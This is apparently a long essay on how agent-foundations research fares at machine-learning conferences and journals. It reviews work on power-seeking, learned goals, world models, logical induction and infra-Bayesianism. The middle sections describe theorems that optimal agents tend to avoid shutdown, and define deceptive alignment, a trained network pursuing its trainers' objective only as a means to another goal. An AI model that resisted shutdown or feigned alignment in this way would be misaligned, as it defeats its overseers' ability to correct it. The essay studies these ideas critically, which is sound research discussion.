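A single rejection is weak evidence of whether a paper suits the venue, even for mainstream topics such as image classification. A run of rejections is stronger evidence, but it can also happen by chance. If ten different papers each had a 25% chance of acceptance, all ten would be rejected about 6% of the time. Agent foundations is a small field, so it would take years of steady submissions for its acceptance rate to reveal a bias against it.

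The conferences have grown a great deal since both experiments. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The chairs accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions (24.5%), with the help of 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, so each area chair had about 13 papers. ICLR 2026 was similar in size, with 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, about four reviews each (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27% of the submissions but 39% of those that reached a decision, since authors withdrew about 5,000.

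The 2025 NeurIPS chairs acknowledge that growth makes reviewing noisier. They had to recruit less experienced people, and they write that existing reviewers "may not be topically qualified" for new subjects. They also relied more on software to match reviewers with papers and less on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to handle, because some reviewers had used bidding to help their friends. This is a reasonable precaution against cheating, but it probably hurts small fields more than large ones. If only a handful of reviewers understand Vingean reflection, bidding is the easiest way for them to find the one paper about it.

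ICML now requires each submission to nominate a qualified reviewer, so that authors share the reviewing work they create. This puts newcomers at a further disadvantage, because the number of reviewers from a subject depends on its number of submissions. A subject with three submissions adds only about three reviewers, and the matching system may well assign them to papers on other subjects.

The consistency experiments measured noise in reviewing, not whether the reviewers' standards suit conceptual work. Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong about a conceptual paper, for example because every member expects papers to include an experiment. The results are a reason not to infer much from a single decision, but they don't show that the conferences are unbiased.

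### Position papers

The most obvious exception to the usual standards is the position-paper track, where authors argue for a view instead of reporting a result. ICML introduced one in 2024 and NeurIPS followed in 2025.

The first NeurIPS position paper track accepted 40 papers, about 8% of the 496 that got full consideration (NeurIPS, 2025). Engelhardt and Gorman, in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, report 657 submissions, of which they and their colleagues desk-rejected 140. They gave priority to papers whose positions were easy to grasp, and turned away many "semi-technical papers" that mainly promoted the authors' own method. The acceptance rate was low partly because the chairs wanted to give each accepted author a lot of publicity. They rejected some excellent papers "requiring specialized expertise that might limit broader engagement", and an agent-foundations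 paper would have been easy to reject on those grounds.

The NeurIPS organizers acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical topics and that around 35% of the 2025 track's reviewers had been unresponsive. For 2026, they promised to draw reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks, bring acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks, and give more weight to how well authors argue and less to how much discussion a paper might provoke.

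A definition would not qualify as a position paper by itself. NeurIPS asks for papers that "argue for a viewpoint or perspective about what should be done", with the position stated in the title. ICML asks reviewers to mark whether a paper takes a position, and to answer no if it only describes new research. "A definition of trust between agents" would fail. "Safety researchers should define trust as not wanting to modify" might pass if it defended that claim against rival definitions.

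One of NeurIPS's own examples comes close to this. In *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that questions about cause and effect need no formal tools beyond ordinary probability. NeurIPS classes it as a position paper because it takes "a conceptual stance on how causal inference should be framed". The paper is an attempt to clear up a confusion about a topic that agent-foundations researchers also worry about.

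Still, position-paper tracks suit some deconfusion work better than others. NeurIPS may reject a position paper that clearly belongs in another track, so a definition with good theorems has to go to the main track under Theory. That leaves the position track for conceptual work with a thesis that someone could oppose. ICML also has reviewers rate a paper's potential to inspire discussion. Deconfusion is most successful when it settles a question so thoroughly that the answer looks obvious, but a paper that does this might score badly on that criterion.

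NeurIPS also found that 273 of the 969 submissions to the 2026 track, or 28%, got the maximum score from a detector of AI-generated text. This score means that the detector found signs of AI use throughout a paper, not that AI wrote all of it. The track requires people to write the papers substantially themselves. Reviewers who suspect that AI produced one fluent argument will probably read the next one less generously, even if it took years to develop.

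### Transactions on Machine Learning Research

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022 with rolling submissions, departs further from the conferences' standards. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's audience would be interested in the findings. Its acceptance criteria explicitly bar reviewers from rejecting a paper for lacking a record benchmark score or a sufficiently novel method.

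Under TMLR's criteria, reviewers of conceptual work don't have to guess its future impact, which nobody can do well for a new definition. The criteria also allow a modest paper to succeed, because a small audience is enough and authors who claim too much can fix the problem by claiming less. For instance, Demski and colleagues openly call one of the assumptions behind their theorem on trust unjustifiable. At a selective conference, a reviewer could use that admission as an excuse to lower the paper's score. At TMLR, the theorem only has to follow from the assumption, as long as the authors don't present it as more than that.

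The first criterion is still hard to apply to a definition, because it isn't obvious what counts as evidence that a definition is right. The sensible answer is worked cases in which the definition gives better verdicts than its rivals. One of the 2016 reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* asked for something similar. If an author can't supply such cases, the work has a problem that a more welcoming venue won't solve.

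TMLR papers can now also reach the conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 journal papers to present at this year's meeting, 64 of them from TMLR. They include a convergence analysis for a class of optimization problems and work on robot learning and object detection. TMLR therefore offers acceptance on terms a careful conceptual paper could meet, and some visibility afterwards. It can't promise competent review of such a paper, because its reviewers come from the same machine-learning community, where few people have thought about how an agent could trust its successor.

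## Agency questions rewritten as machine-learning papers

The argument that deconfusion has no venue partly assumes that rewriting deconfusion work hides or loses its value. Three questions about agency did reach machine-learning conferences in rewritten form: whether agents with very different goals would all seek power, whether training can give a system a goal that nobody intended, and whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world.

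### Power-seeking

Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown because doing so helps with almost any final goal. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun suspected that they were merely attributing human instincts to machines.

Turner, Smith and colleagues took the dispute over power-seeking to NeurIPS in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They modeled the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. They replaced the question of whether an intelligent agent would seek power with the question of how many reward functions have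 an optimal policy that keeps options open.

In a small example, an agent can go left to state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction, from which it moves to B, C or D and stays there forever. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. Going right is therefore optimal three times in four, even though the agent doesn't value power for its own sake.

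Real designers don't pick rewards at random, so Turner and colleagues count rearrangements instead. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, to the states. Of these, 6 put the 9 on A and 18 put it somewhere on the right. The general proof is simpler but gives a weaker result. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns every assignment that favors left into a different one that favors right, so at least as many favor right as left. In the paper, "most reward functions" means this kind of majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later raised the bound from one half to three quarters for a toy environment from the first paper.

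The paper also defines power, as the average over possible reward functions of how well the agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 0.5 and the junction has 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

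The main theorem has stricter conditions than the example suggests. The agent must see the whole state, the number of states must be finite, and the policy must be exactly optimal for long-run average reward. The theorem compares two sets of patterns that the agent could settle into, where a pattern is the share of time it spends in each state. A relabeling that swaps pairs of states must fit one set inside the other, and neither set may share states with any other pattern worth choosing. Under these conditions, the agent tends to settle into a pattern from the larger set. For agents that discount the future, the results require symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. A corollary covers shutdown, usually modeled as a state with no exit. If there are many other states where the agent could stay, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

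The rewritten question leaves out learned, imperfect agents and, more importantly, everyone else in the world. People had worried about power-seeking because it could disempower others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) criticizes this gap. Thorstad writes that money helps with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He also proposes a "Dreamland", which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the small example, suppose A is split into nine states that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. Nine of the twelve final states are now on the left,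 so going left is optimal three times in four. Either this trick would make agents accept confinement, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what goals agents will have. The second seems much more likely. Turner and colleagues had noted in their paper that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

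Alex Turner himself became a harsher critic. On the podcast AXRP in September 2021, he was already calling objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from advanced AI. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He objects that reward in modern training controls how strongly each experience changes the network and need not become the network's goal, so counting reward functions doesn't count the goals that training would produce. The essay quotes a parallel argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that networks trained on addition problems learn to add, even though vastly more functions would just memorize the problems.

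Turner traces the confusion to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so it predates the rewriting. If anything, the theorem helped expose it. A claim about "most goals" is hard to dispute while it stays vague, and Thorstad could build Dreamland only because the paper defined exactly what it was counting. However, a reader who took away only the title would be more confused than before.

### Learned goals

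*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks when training would produce a system that is itself an optimizer, and what that system would optimize for. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure rather than behavior, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching.

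Training is also a search, through possible network weights. If it finds a network that itself runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. They call the problem of matching its objective to the training objective inner alignment. In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, since either would succeed in training. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which the network understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

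The work consists of definitions, distinctions and conjectures, and contains no new experiment. It circulated as a preprint that lists no conference or journal. Hubinger and his coauthors may never have submitted it to one, so the missing venue doesn't show that reviewers rejected it.

Other researchers produced the part that did reach a conference. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first posted their experiments under the label "objective robustness", and ICML published them in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but pursues something other than the intended reward. An agent that no longer acts capably has a capability failure instead.

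In the video game CoinRun, an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another experiment is very close to the red-door example. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests and trained on levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they kept collecting keys they had no use for. The ideas for one of the maze tests and the key game came from Alignment Forum posts, which the paper cites.

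Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without relying on subjective impressions. They compare how probable a path through the environment would be if some reward function guided it with how probable it would be under unoptimized rules of behavior. In a small grid world, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked competently to the wrong square, and about 0.07 to one that got stuck. They admit that the calculation is impractical in large environments.

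The ICML paper showed that a trained network can be competent and have the wrong apparent goal, even when the reward is correct. Hubinger and colleagues had only argued that this could happen. But Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and they chose their term partly to avoid depending on a notion of optimization. They mention internal search and deception as possible dangers, but they did not test for either in their experiments.

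The CoinRun experiments also showed that the agent's two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, which the thought experiment could not have shown. One component, the "critic", estimates how valuable each situation is, and the other, the "actor", chooses moves. The critic put the highest value on standing at the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. This is evidence against assuming that a trained system has a single inner objective to discover.

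Later researchers worked on the tractable part. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the CoinRun result and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) treats the failure as a problem to solve with a new training method. Thorstad objects that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This is a fair objection to arguing from CoinRun to catastrophe, but it has little bearing on deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system could also explain what its trainers wanted.

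### World models

The question of whether capable agents need a model of the world is older than agent foundations. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved a much weaker claim, that some optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Such a regulator might respond in the same way to every state. John Wentworth, an agent-foundations researcher, discussed this weakness online in 2021, and he also proposed looking for "selection theorems" about what structure an agent must have if some process has selected it for doing well.

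*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, ICLR 2024) cites Wentworth and proves a stronger result. Its agent makes one decision in a world of variables linked by cause and effect. When something changes one or more of these variables, the agent knows what has changed and must decide well without retraining. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of that of the best possible decision rule. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff, and that the best rule depends on how those variables are distributed. It also assumes that regret is low under every "local" change, which alters a variable's value without reference to other variables, and under every random mixture of such changes.

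If the agent has zero regret, its decisions determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the payoff, except in finely tuned worlds. If its regret is small, they determine an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to choose well under such changes.

The method of proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor gets a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease, and so guesses yes when the disease is more likely than not. An observer tells the doctor that, with probability q, something has given the patient the disease for certain, and that otherwise the patient is an ordinary one from the ward. If the doctor switches from no to yes at q = 1/3, the observer can work out the disease rate p in the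 ward:

1/3 + (2/3)p = 1/2, and therefore p = 1/4

Other interventions reveal other probabilities and which variables affect which. Richens and Everitt tried the approach on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with regret.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, moved from new conditions to new goals. ICML lists the paper as *General Agents Need World Models*. Its agent acts repeatedly in a finite, fully visible world whose rules don't change and where every state is reachable from every other. The agent accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that a given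 action in a given state leads to some next state, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can compute an estimate P̂ with:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent is only half as reliable as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimated probability of a fifty-fifty transition would be off by at most 0.1. The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an action produce a certain result at most k times in n tries or making it do so more than k times. The value of k/n at which the agent's choice switches is close to the true probability. A second theorem shows that no such estimate is possible for an agent that pursues only immediate results, because its choices are compatible with any transition probabilities.

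No realistic agent does reasonably well at every goal. In the experiment, set in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result matters more for practical use than the theorem does, though it comes from one very small world.

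Agent-foundations researchers welcomed the work but disputed its wording. In *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, the LessWrong writer Dalcy called the 2024 paper a real advance for selection theorems but found "world model" misleading. The theorem concerns what an observer can reconstruct from the agent's decisions, and does not show that the agent stores or consults a model. In the same way, an observer can compute a utility function from a person's consistent bets even though nothing in the person's head resembles one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. Dalcy also observed that the agent in the 2024 paper learns about changes through a channel outside the world being modeled, whereas a real agent's senses are part of that world. *Embedded Agency*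 illustrates this difference with two characters, Alexei, who acts on his world from outside it, and Emmy, who is part of hers.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair responded to the 2025 theorem with one of their own in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026). They note that the 2025 theorem demands a lot of the agent, which must succeed at a class of goals that amounts to modeling each transition. They instead study a policy that is optimal for a single reward and measure how much information about the environment it contains. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), a paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, replaces the worst-case guarantee with an average one and proves theorems explicitly called "selection theorems".

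Machine-learning engineers have interpreted the result with fewer qualifications. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which argues for building a world model for language environments, cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. But if every sufficiently general agent already has an implicit world model, the theorem alone is a weak reason to build a separate one.

### Counterexamples or a selected subset

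The accepted papers all start from a setting that reviewers knew, such as Markov decision processes, a standard suite of video games or causal networks. Each contains a proof or an experiment that a reviewer can assess without deciding whether the underlying concept is the right one. Less obviously, each also replaces a question about the inside of an agent with one about its behavior or surroundings. The question of what an agent wants became how many reward functions favor a move, the question of what it searches for became where it runs in a video game when the coin is moved, and the question of what it represents became what an observer can infer from its choices.

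Rewriting an agency question as a machine-learning paper does lose something, but less than "the value". Goal misgeneralization is the best counterexample to Soares's premise. The paper's abstract plainly states the distinction between failing incompetently and failing competently. Later researchers adopted that distinction along with the experiments, and readers gave credit for the clarification itself. The world-model papers are nearly as good as counterexamples, because agent-foundations researchers recognized their own question in them and could say precisely which part remained open.

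However, these papers are poor evidence about the field as a whole. Richens and Everitt work at Google DeepMind and Turner was trained in reinforcement learning, so they already knew how to write for machine-learning reviewers. Failed attempts are mostly invisible. The questions were also unusually easy to translate, since machine learning already had precise notions of reward, generalization and prediction. It has no comparably precise notion of an agent that is part of the world it models or that must trust its own future reasoning. Langosco and colleagues list the embedded agent among the problems for future work. Getting a paper on the Löbian obstacle into a main track, with reviewers who understood why the obstacle mattered, would be a much harder test of Soares's premise.

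## What theory venues count as a contribution

A paper on the Löbian obstacle seems better suited to a conference that values theorems and doesn't require experiments. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve with limited data, time or feedback. Its two specialist conferences are the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT). COLT's list of topics includes reinforcement learning, causality and game theory, which all matter to agent foundations, but not logic or self-reference.

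### What COLT and ALT require

COLT's 2027 *Call for Papers* requires submissions to include every proof needed to support their results. Appendices can be any length, but the main text is limited to 12 pages. Reviewers judge novelty and significance mainly from the main text, which must contain enough of the proofs to convince them. ALT also requires all proofs, and its 2027 *Submission instructions* warn that reviewers may stop reading after page 12. ALT judges papers on clarity, significance and originality. It publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so outsiders can see what reviewers valued in those papers but not why they rejected others.

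Neither conference explicitly requires a paper to contain a theorem or extend earlier results. In its 2026 *Call for papers*, ALT even welcomes contributions to "new or existing learning problems". But rules about proofs make little sense for a paper with nothing to prove, and reviewers judging novelty will look for earlier theorems to compare with. A typical paper therefore states a mathematical model of learning, proves something about it, and explains how the result improves on known ones.

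### Why a definition needs a theorem

Reviewers can check a proof, and a proof can show that a definition is useful, but not that it captures the right idea. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by the agent-foundations researchers Appel and Kosoy (2025), builds on a definition that has been proved useful in this way, the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to learn to act well.

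Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Under one hypothesis, lever 1 gives an average reward of 0.6 per pull and lever 2 gives 0.5. Under another, lever 1 still gives 0.6 but lever 2 gives 0.9. An agent that only pulls lever 1 can't find out which hypothesis is true, and if the second is true, it loses an average of 0.3 per pull compared with pulling lever 2. If the first is true, trying lever 2 loses 0.1 per pull. The coefficient is roughly the largest loss per round that the agent still risks under hypotheses it can't yet tell apart, assuming it mixes its actions as well as possible.

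Several other numbers could express the same difficulty. This one is worth using because it nearly determines the regret, which is the agent's total shortfall compared with the best available strategy. One theorem gives an algorithm whose regret is never much more than the coefficient implies, and another shows that no algorithm can do much better.

Appel and Kosoy then changed the definition for a harder setting, because with the old version they could not prove any guarantee for hypotheses too far from the agent's current beliefs. The definition was therefore shaped partly by what they could prove. Deconfusion researchers usually work in the opposite order, first looking for the right definition and then proving whatever theorems it allows. Theoretical computer scientists are familiar with this problem and founded a conference for conceptual papers, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science,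 in response.

COLT also publishes open problems, which authors can submit in up to four pages. This format could suit agent foundations, since some of the field's work consists of problem statements. However, in COLT's *Call for Open Problems* for 2026, the organizers tell authors to ask whether a paper that solved the problem would be "a clear accept to COLT", and to reconsider submitting unless the answer is an unambiguous yes. They also expect a clear statement of the problem, its background, and any partial results or known barriers.

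In one setting, the regret of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but the algorithm is very slow. They leave open whether an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the problem's size, can do as well. That question would fit COLT's format, and anyone in the field would recognize an answer. The format is for problems that have already been named precisely, but deconfusion often starts earlier, when researchers can't yet say what an answer would look like. In MIRI's 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem.

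### Logical induction

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably assign a 10% probability to it being a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The probability must therefore be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't, so a reasoner has to know the digit already to assign the right one.

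*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.2 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 20 cents. A slow theorem prover settles one claim after another. A trader is any efficiently computable strategy for placing buy and sell orders in response to each day's prices.

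A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some combination of true and false claims that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.2, and about one in ten of them is true. A trader sells one share, waits for the theorem prover to settle the claim, then sells a share in another. Each sale brings in $0.20 and costs $1 one time in ten, so the average profit is $0.10. After 1,000 sales the trader is about $100 ahead. An unlucky run of 7s can put the trader behind for a while, but only by a finite amount.

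Because the trader waits for each claim to be settled before selling another share, it never risks more than another $0.80. If it sold 1,000 shares before the theorem prover had settled any of the claims, it could lose $800, and if it kept selling faster than claims were settled, its possible losses would be unbounded. The trader that waits exploits the reasoner, so a reasoner whose price stays at 0.2 fails the criterion. A reasoner whose price stays at 0.05 also fails, because a trader can exploit it by buying shares. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the price has to approach 0.1.

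The main theorem is that, for any theorem prover running in the background, some computable reasoner satisfies the criterion. The construction limits the budgets of all the efficient traders and combines them into one firm. Each day it finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. Such prices always exist because the definition requires traders to respond smoothly to prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

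Many other properties follow from the criterion. For example, the price of each claim must eventually converge, because otherwise a trader could exploit the reasoner by repeatedly buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed theirs to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it also has the other ten. This is good evidence for the definition, and most definitions in agent foundations lack comparable support.

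The full paper, a preprint from September 2016, is more than 120 pages long. In July 2017 its authors published a 15-page version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), an interdisciplinary conference. They left out the proofs for lack of space and referred readers to the preprint. The new title refers to a problem logicians already recognized: standard theories treat reasoners as if they knew every logical consequence of their beliefs.

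When it introduces the list of desirable properties, the TARK version also drops the preprint's caveat that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". This omission is a small example of what Soares, one of the authors, later apologized for. But both versions begin with the digit of π and say plainly what probability theory can't do, so a TARK reader would have learned what the confusion was.

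Soares was excited to have a theory at all, which he called a clue to why people use words like "probably" about mathematics. The theorem matters more to having that theory than his remarks suggest. Anyone could have proposed the criterion that no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner. But until someone proved that such a reasoner exists, the criterion might have been contradictory, as many reasonable criteria involving self-reference are. A referee who credited the paper for its existence theorem would therefore have been nearly right about what it contributed.

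Learning theorists compete to prove better rates, so COLT reviewers would probably have asked how fast the prices improve, and the paper has no good answer. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm wastes resources and has "poor convergence bounds", and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. Soares could accept these limits because he wanted to know whether a good answer was possible in principle.

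### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel did produce rates. They started from Emmy's problem, that the world is too big for her hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to their approach, illustrates the problem with a forecaster who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

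The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. After the four heads, the forecaster has seen five heads (h) in seven flips (n), so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 67%, just as eight tails begin. After the eight tails, it gives tails 65%, just as sixteen heads begin. The forecasts never settle, and they stay wrong for longer in each run.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world by making it a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which all even-numbered coin flips land heads, without restricting the others. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result over the set.

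A betting game shows the difference this makes. Omega, an excellent predictor, can ask either of two yes-or-no questions, each with even odds of a yes. A player who bets wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes his answer doesn't affect the truth and expects to gain 5 cents per round. But Omega foresees his answers and picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would answer both correctly, which happens one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Any bet loses money in the worst case, so she declines to play.

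Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa first set out the theory on LessWrong in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They hoped to apply it to decision theory, embedded agency, reflection and groups of agents, and warned that readers would have to absorb "a tower of novel concepts". They now advise newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because the notation is obsolete.

COLT published a much narrower piece of this programme in its 2025 proceedings, where Appel and Kosoy's paper takes up 83 pages. In each of T rounds, an agent picks an action a, sees an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M gives each action a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may choose any distribution in the set, and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an action is its worst expected reward:

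f(a) = min E_μ[r(a, o)], over all distributions μ in M(a)

Regret compares the agent's rewards with the best guaranteed value, in the least favorable environment θ that fits the model:

REG = max_θ ( T · max_a f(a) − E_θ[total reward over T rounds] )

If the best guarantee in a true model is a reward of 0.7 per round from some lever, then over 1,000 rounds an agent whose expected total reward is 650 in the least favorable environment has a regret of 50. The model doesn't have to specify the lever's exact reward, so it can be true even if the lever actually yields 0.8.

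The agent doesn't know which models are true, so it has to learn. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm imitates a prediction market, an idea they credit to earlier work, including the TARK paper on logical induction. Each model has a bettor with some money, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true model tends to profit whenever the odds are far from what that model allows. No bettor can end up with more than the total wealth, so the odds can't be far off very often. Each round can add at most 1 to the total error. With 1,000 models, the total error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

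A forecast can be too optimistic without contradicting a true model. If the model guarantees at least 0.7 from a lever that really pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that guarantee but still too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. It is rare in agent foundations for a framework to solve a problem it wasn't built for, but this one was invented to give probabilities to mathematical claims and also helps an agent learn how to act.

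The results are easy to compare with earlier ones. For a standard kind of reinforcement learning with uncertain rules, the best earlier bound on regret grew in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and the new one grows in proportion to √T. Leaving other factors aside, this lowers the bound over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. For another kind of problem, the bound now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square. The comparison works much like a benchmark, because a reviewer who doesn't care about the motive for the research can still see that the exponent went down.

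The rewriting left the original motive mostly intact. The introduction argues that the physical world is far too complex for any agent inside it to describe exactly, which is Emmy's situation in plain words. Its examples are a household robot, a self-driving car and a program that manages investments. It doesn't discuss alignment, although MIRI helped fund the paper.

Theory venues have accepted Kosoy's work more than once. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published another of her papers on the subject in 2025, and COLT published her *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) in 2026. In the COLT paper, Kosoy thanks the learning theorist Shay Moran for suggesting she look into "apple tasting", an established problem in which a learner gets feedback on only some of its decisions. Such advice helps an author connect a new model to results reviewers know. *On the Computational Tractability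 of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both papers alongside Kosoy's research agendas, which she first published on forums.

The COLT bounds leave out much of the original question. The most surprising omission is a limit on computing power. The agent's world lies outside its hypotheses because the agent is too small to model it, yet the algorithm may need more computing power than any such agent has. The bounds also keep the agent separate from its environment, with a fixed list of actions, like Alexei at his controller. Kosoy and Appel addressed agents that are part of their world in "infra-Bayesian physicalism", a forum post that Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP in 2022. The bounds also don't cover self-modification or mistakes that an agent can never recover from. Every mistake is recoverable in this setting because the sets M(a) stay the same from round to round, so the best guaranteed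 value is always available again.

Even the premise that a small agent can't learn the exact truth about a large world is open to dispute. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* imagines a learner that has to find out which of two rules assigns numbers to networks. One rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are too hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can identify the rule with one question, by asking about a network of n points that are all connected to each other. The answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied that such cases are contrived and that no practical set of hypotheses would include the real universe. COLT's reviewers didn't have to resolve this dispute, because the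 theorems hold either way.

### TARK as a possible home

TARK comes closer to what Soares wanted. It meets every two years and brings together computer scientists, game theorists, logicians and philosophers. TARK's *Call for papers* for 2025 lists bounded rationality and resource-bounded reasoning among its topics. Authors have ten pages in which they must explain the work's significance to readers from other disciplines. They can put proofs in an optional appendix, whereas COLT requires proofs.

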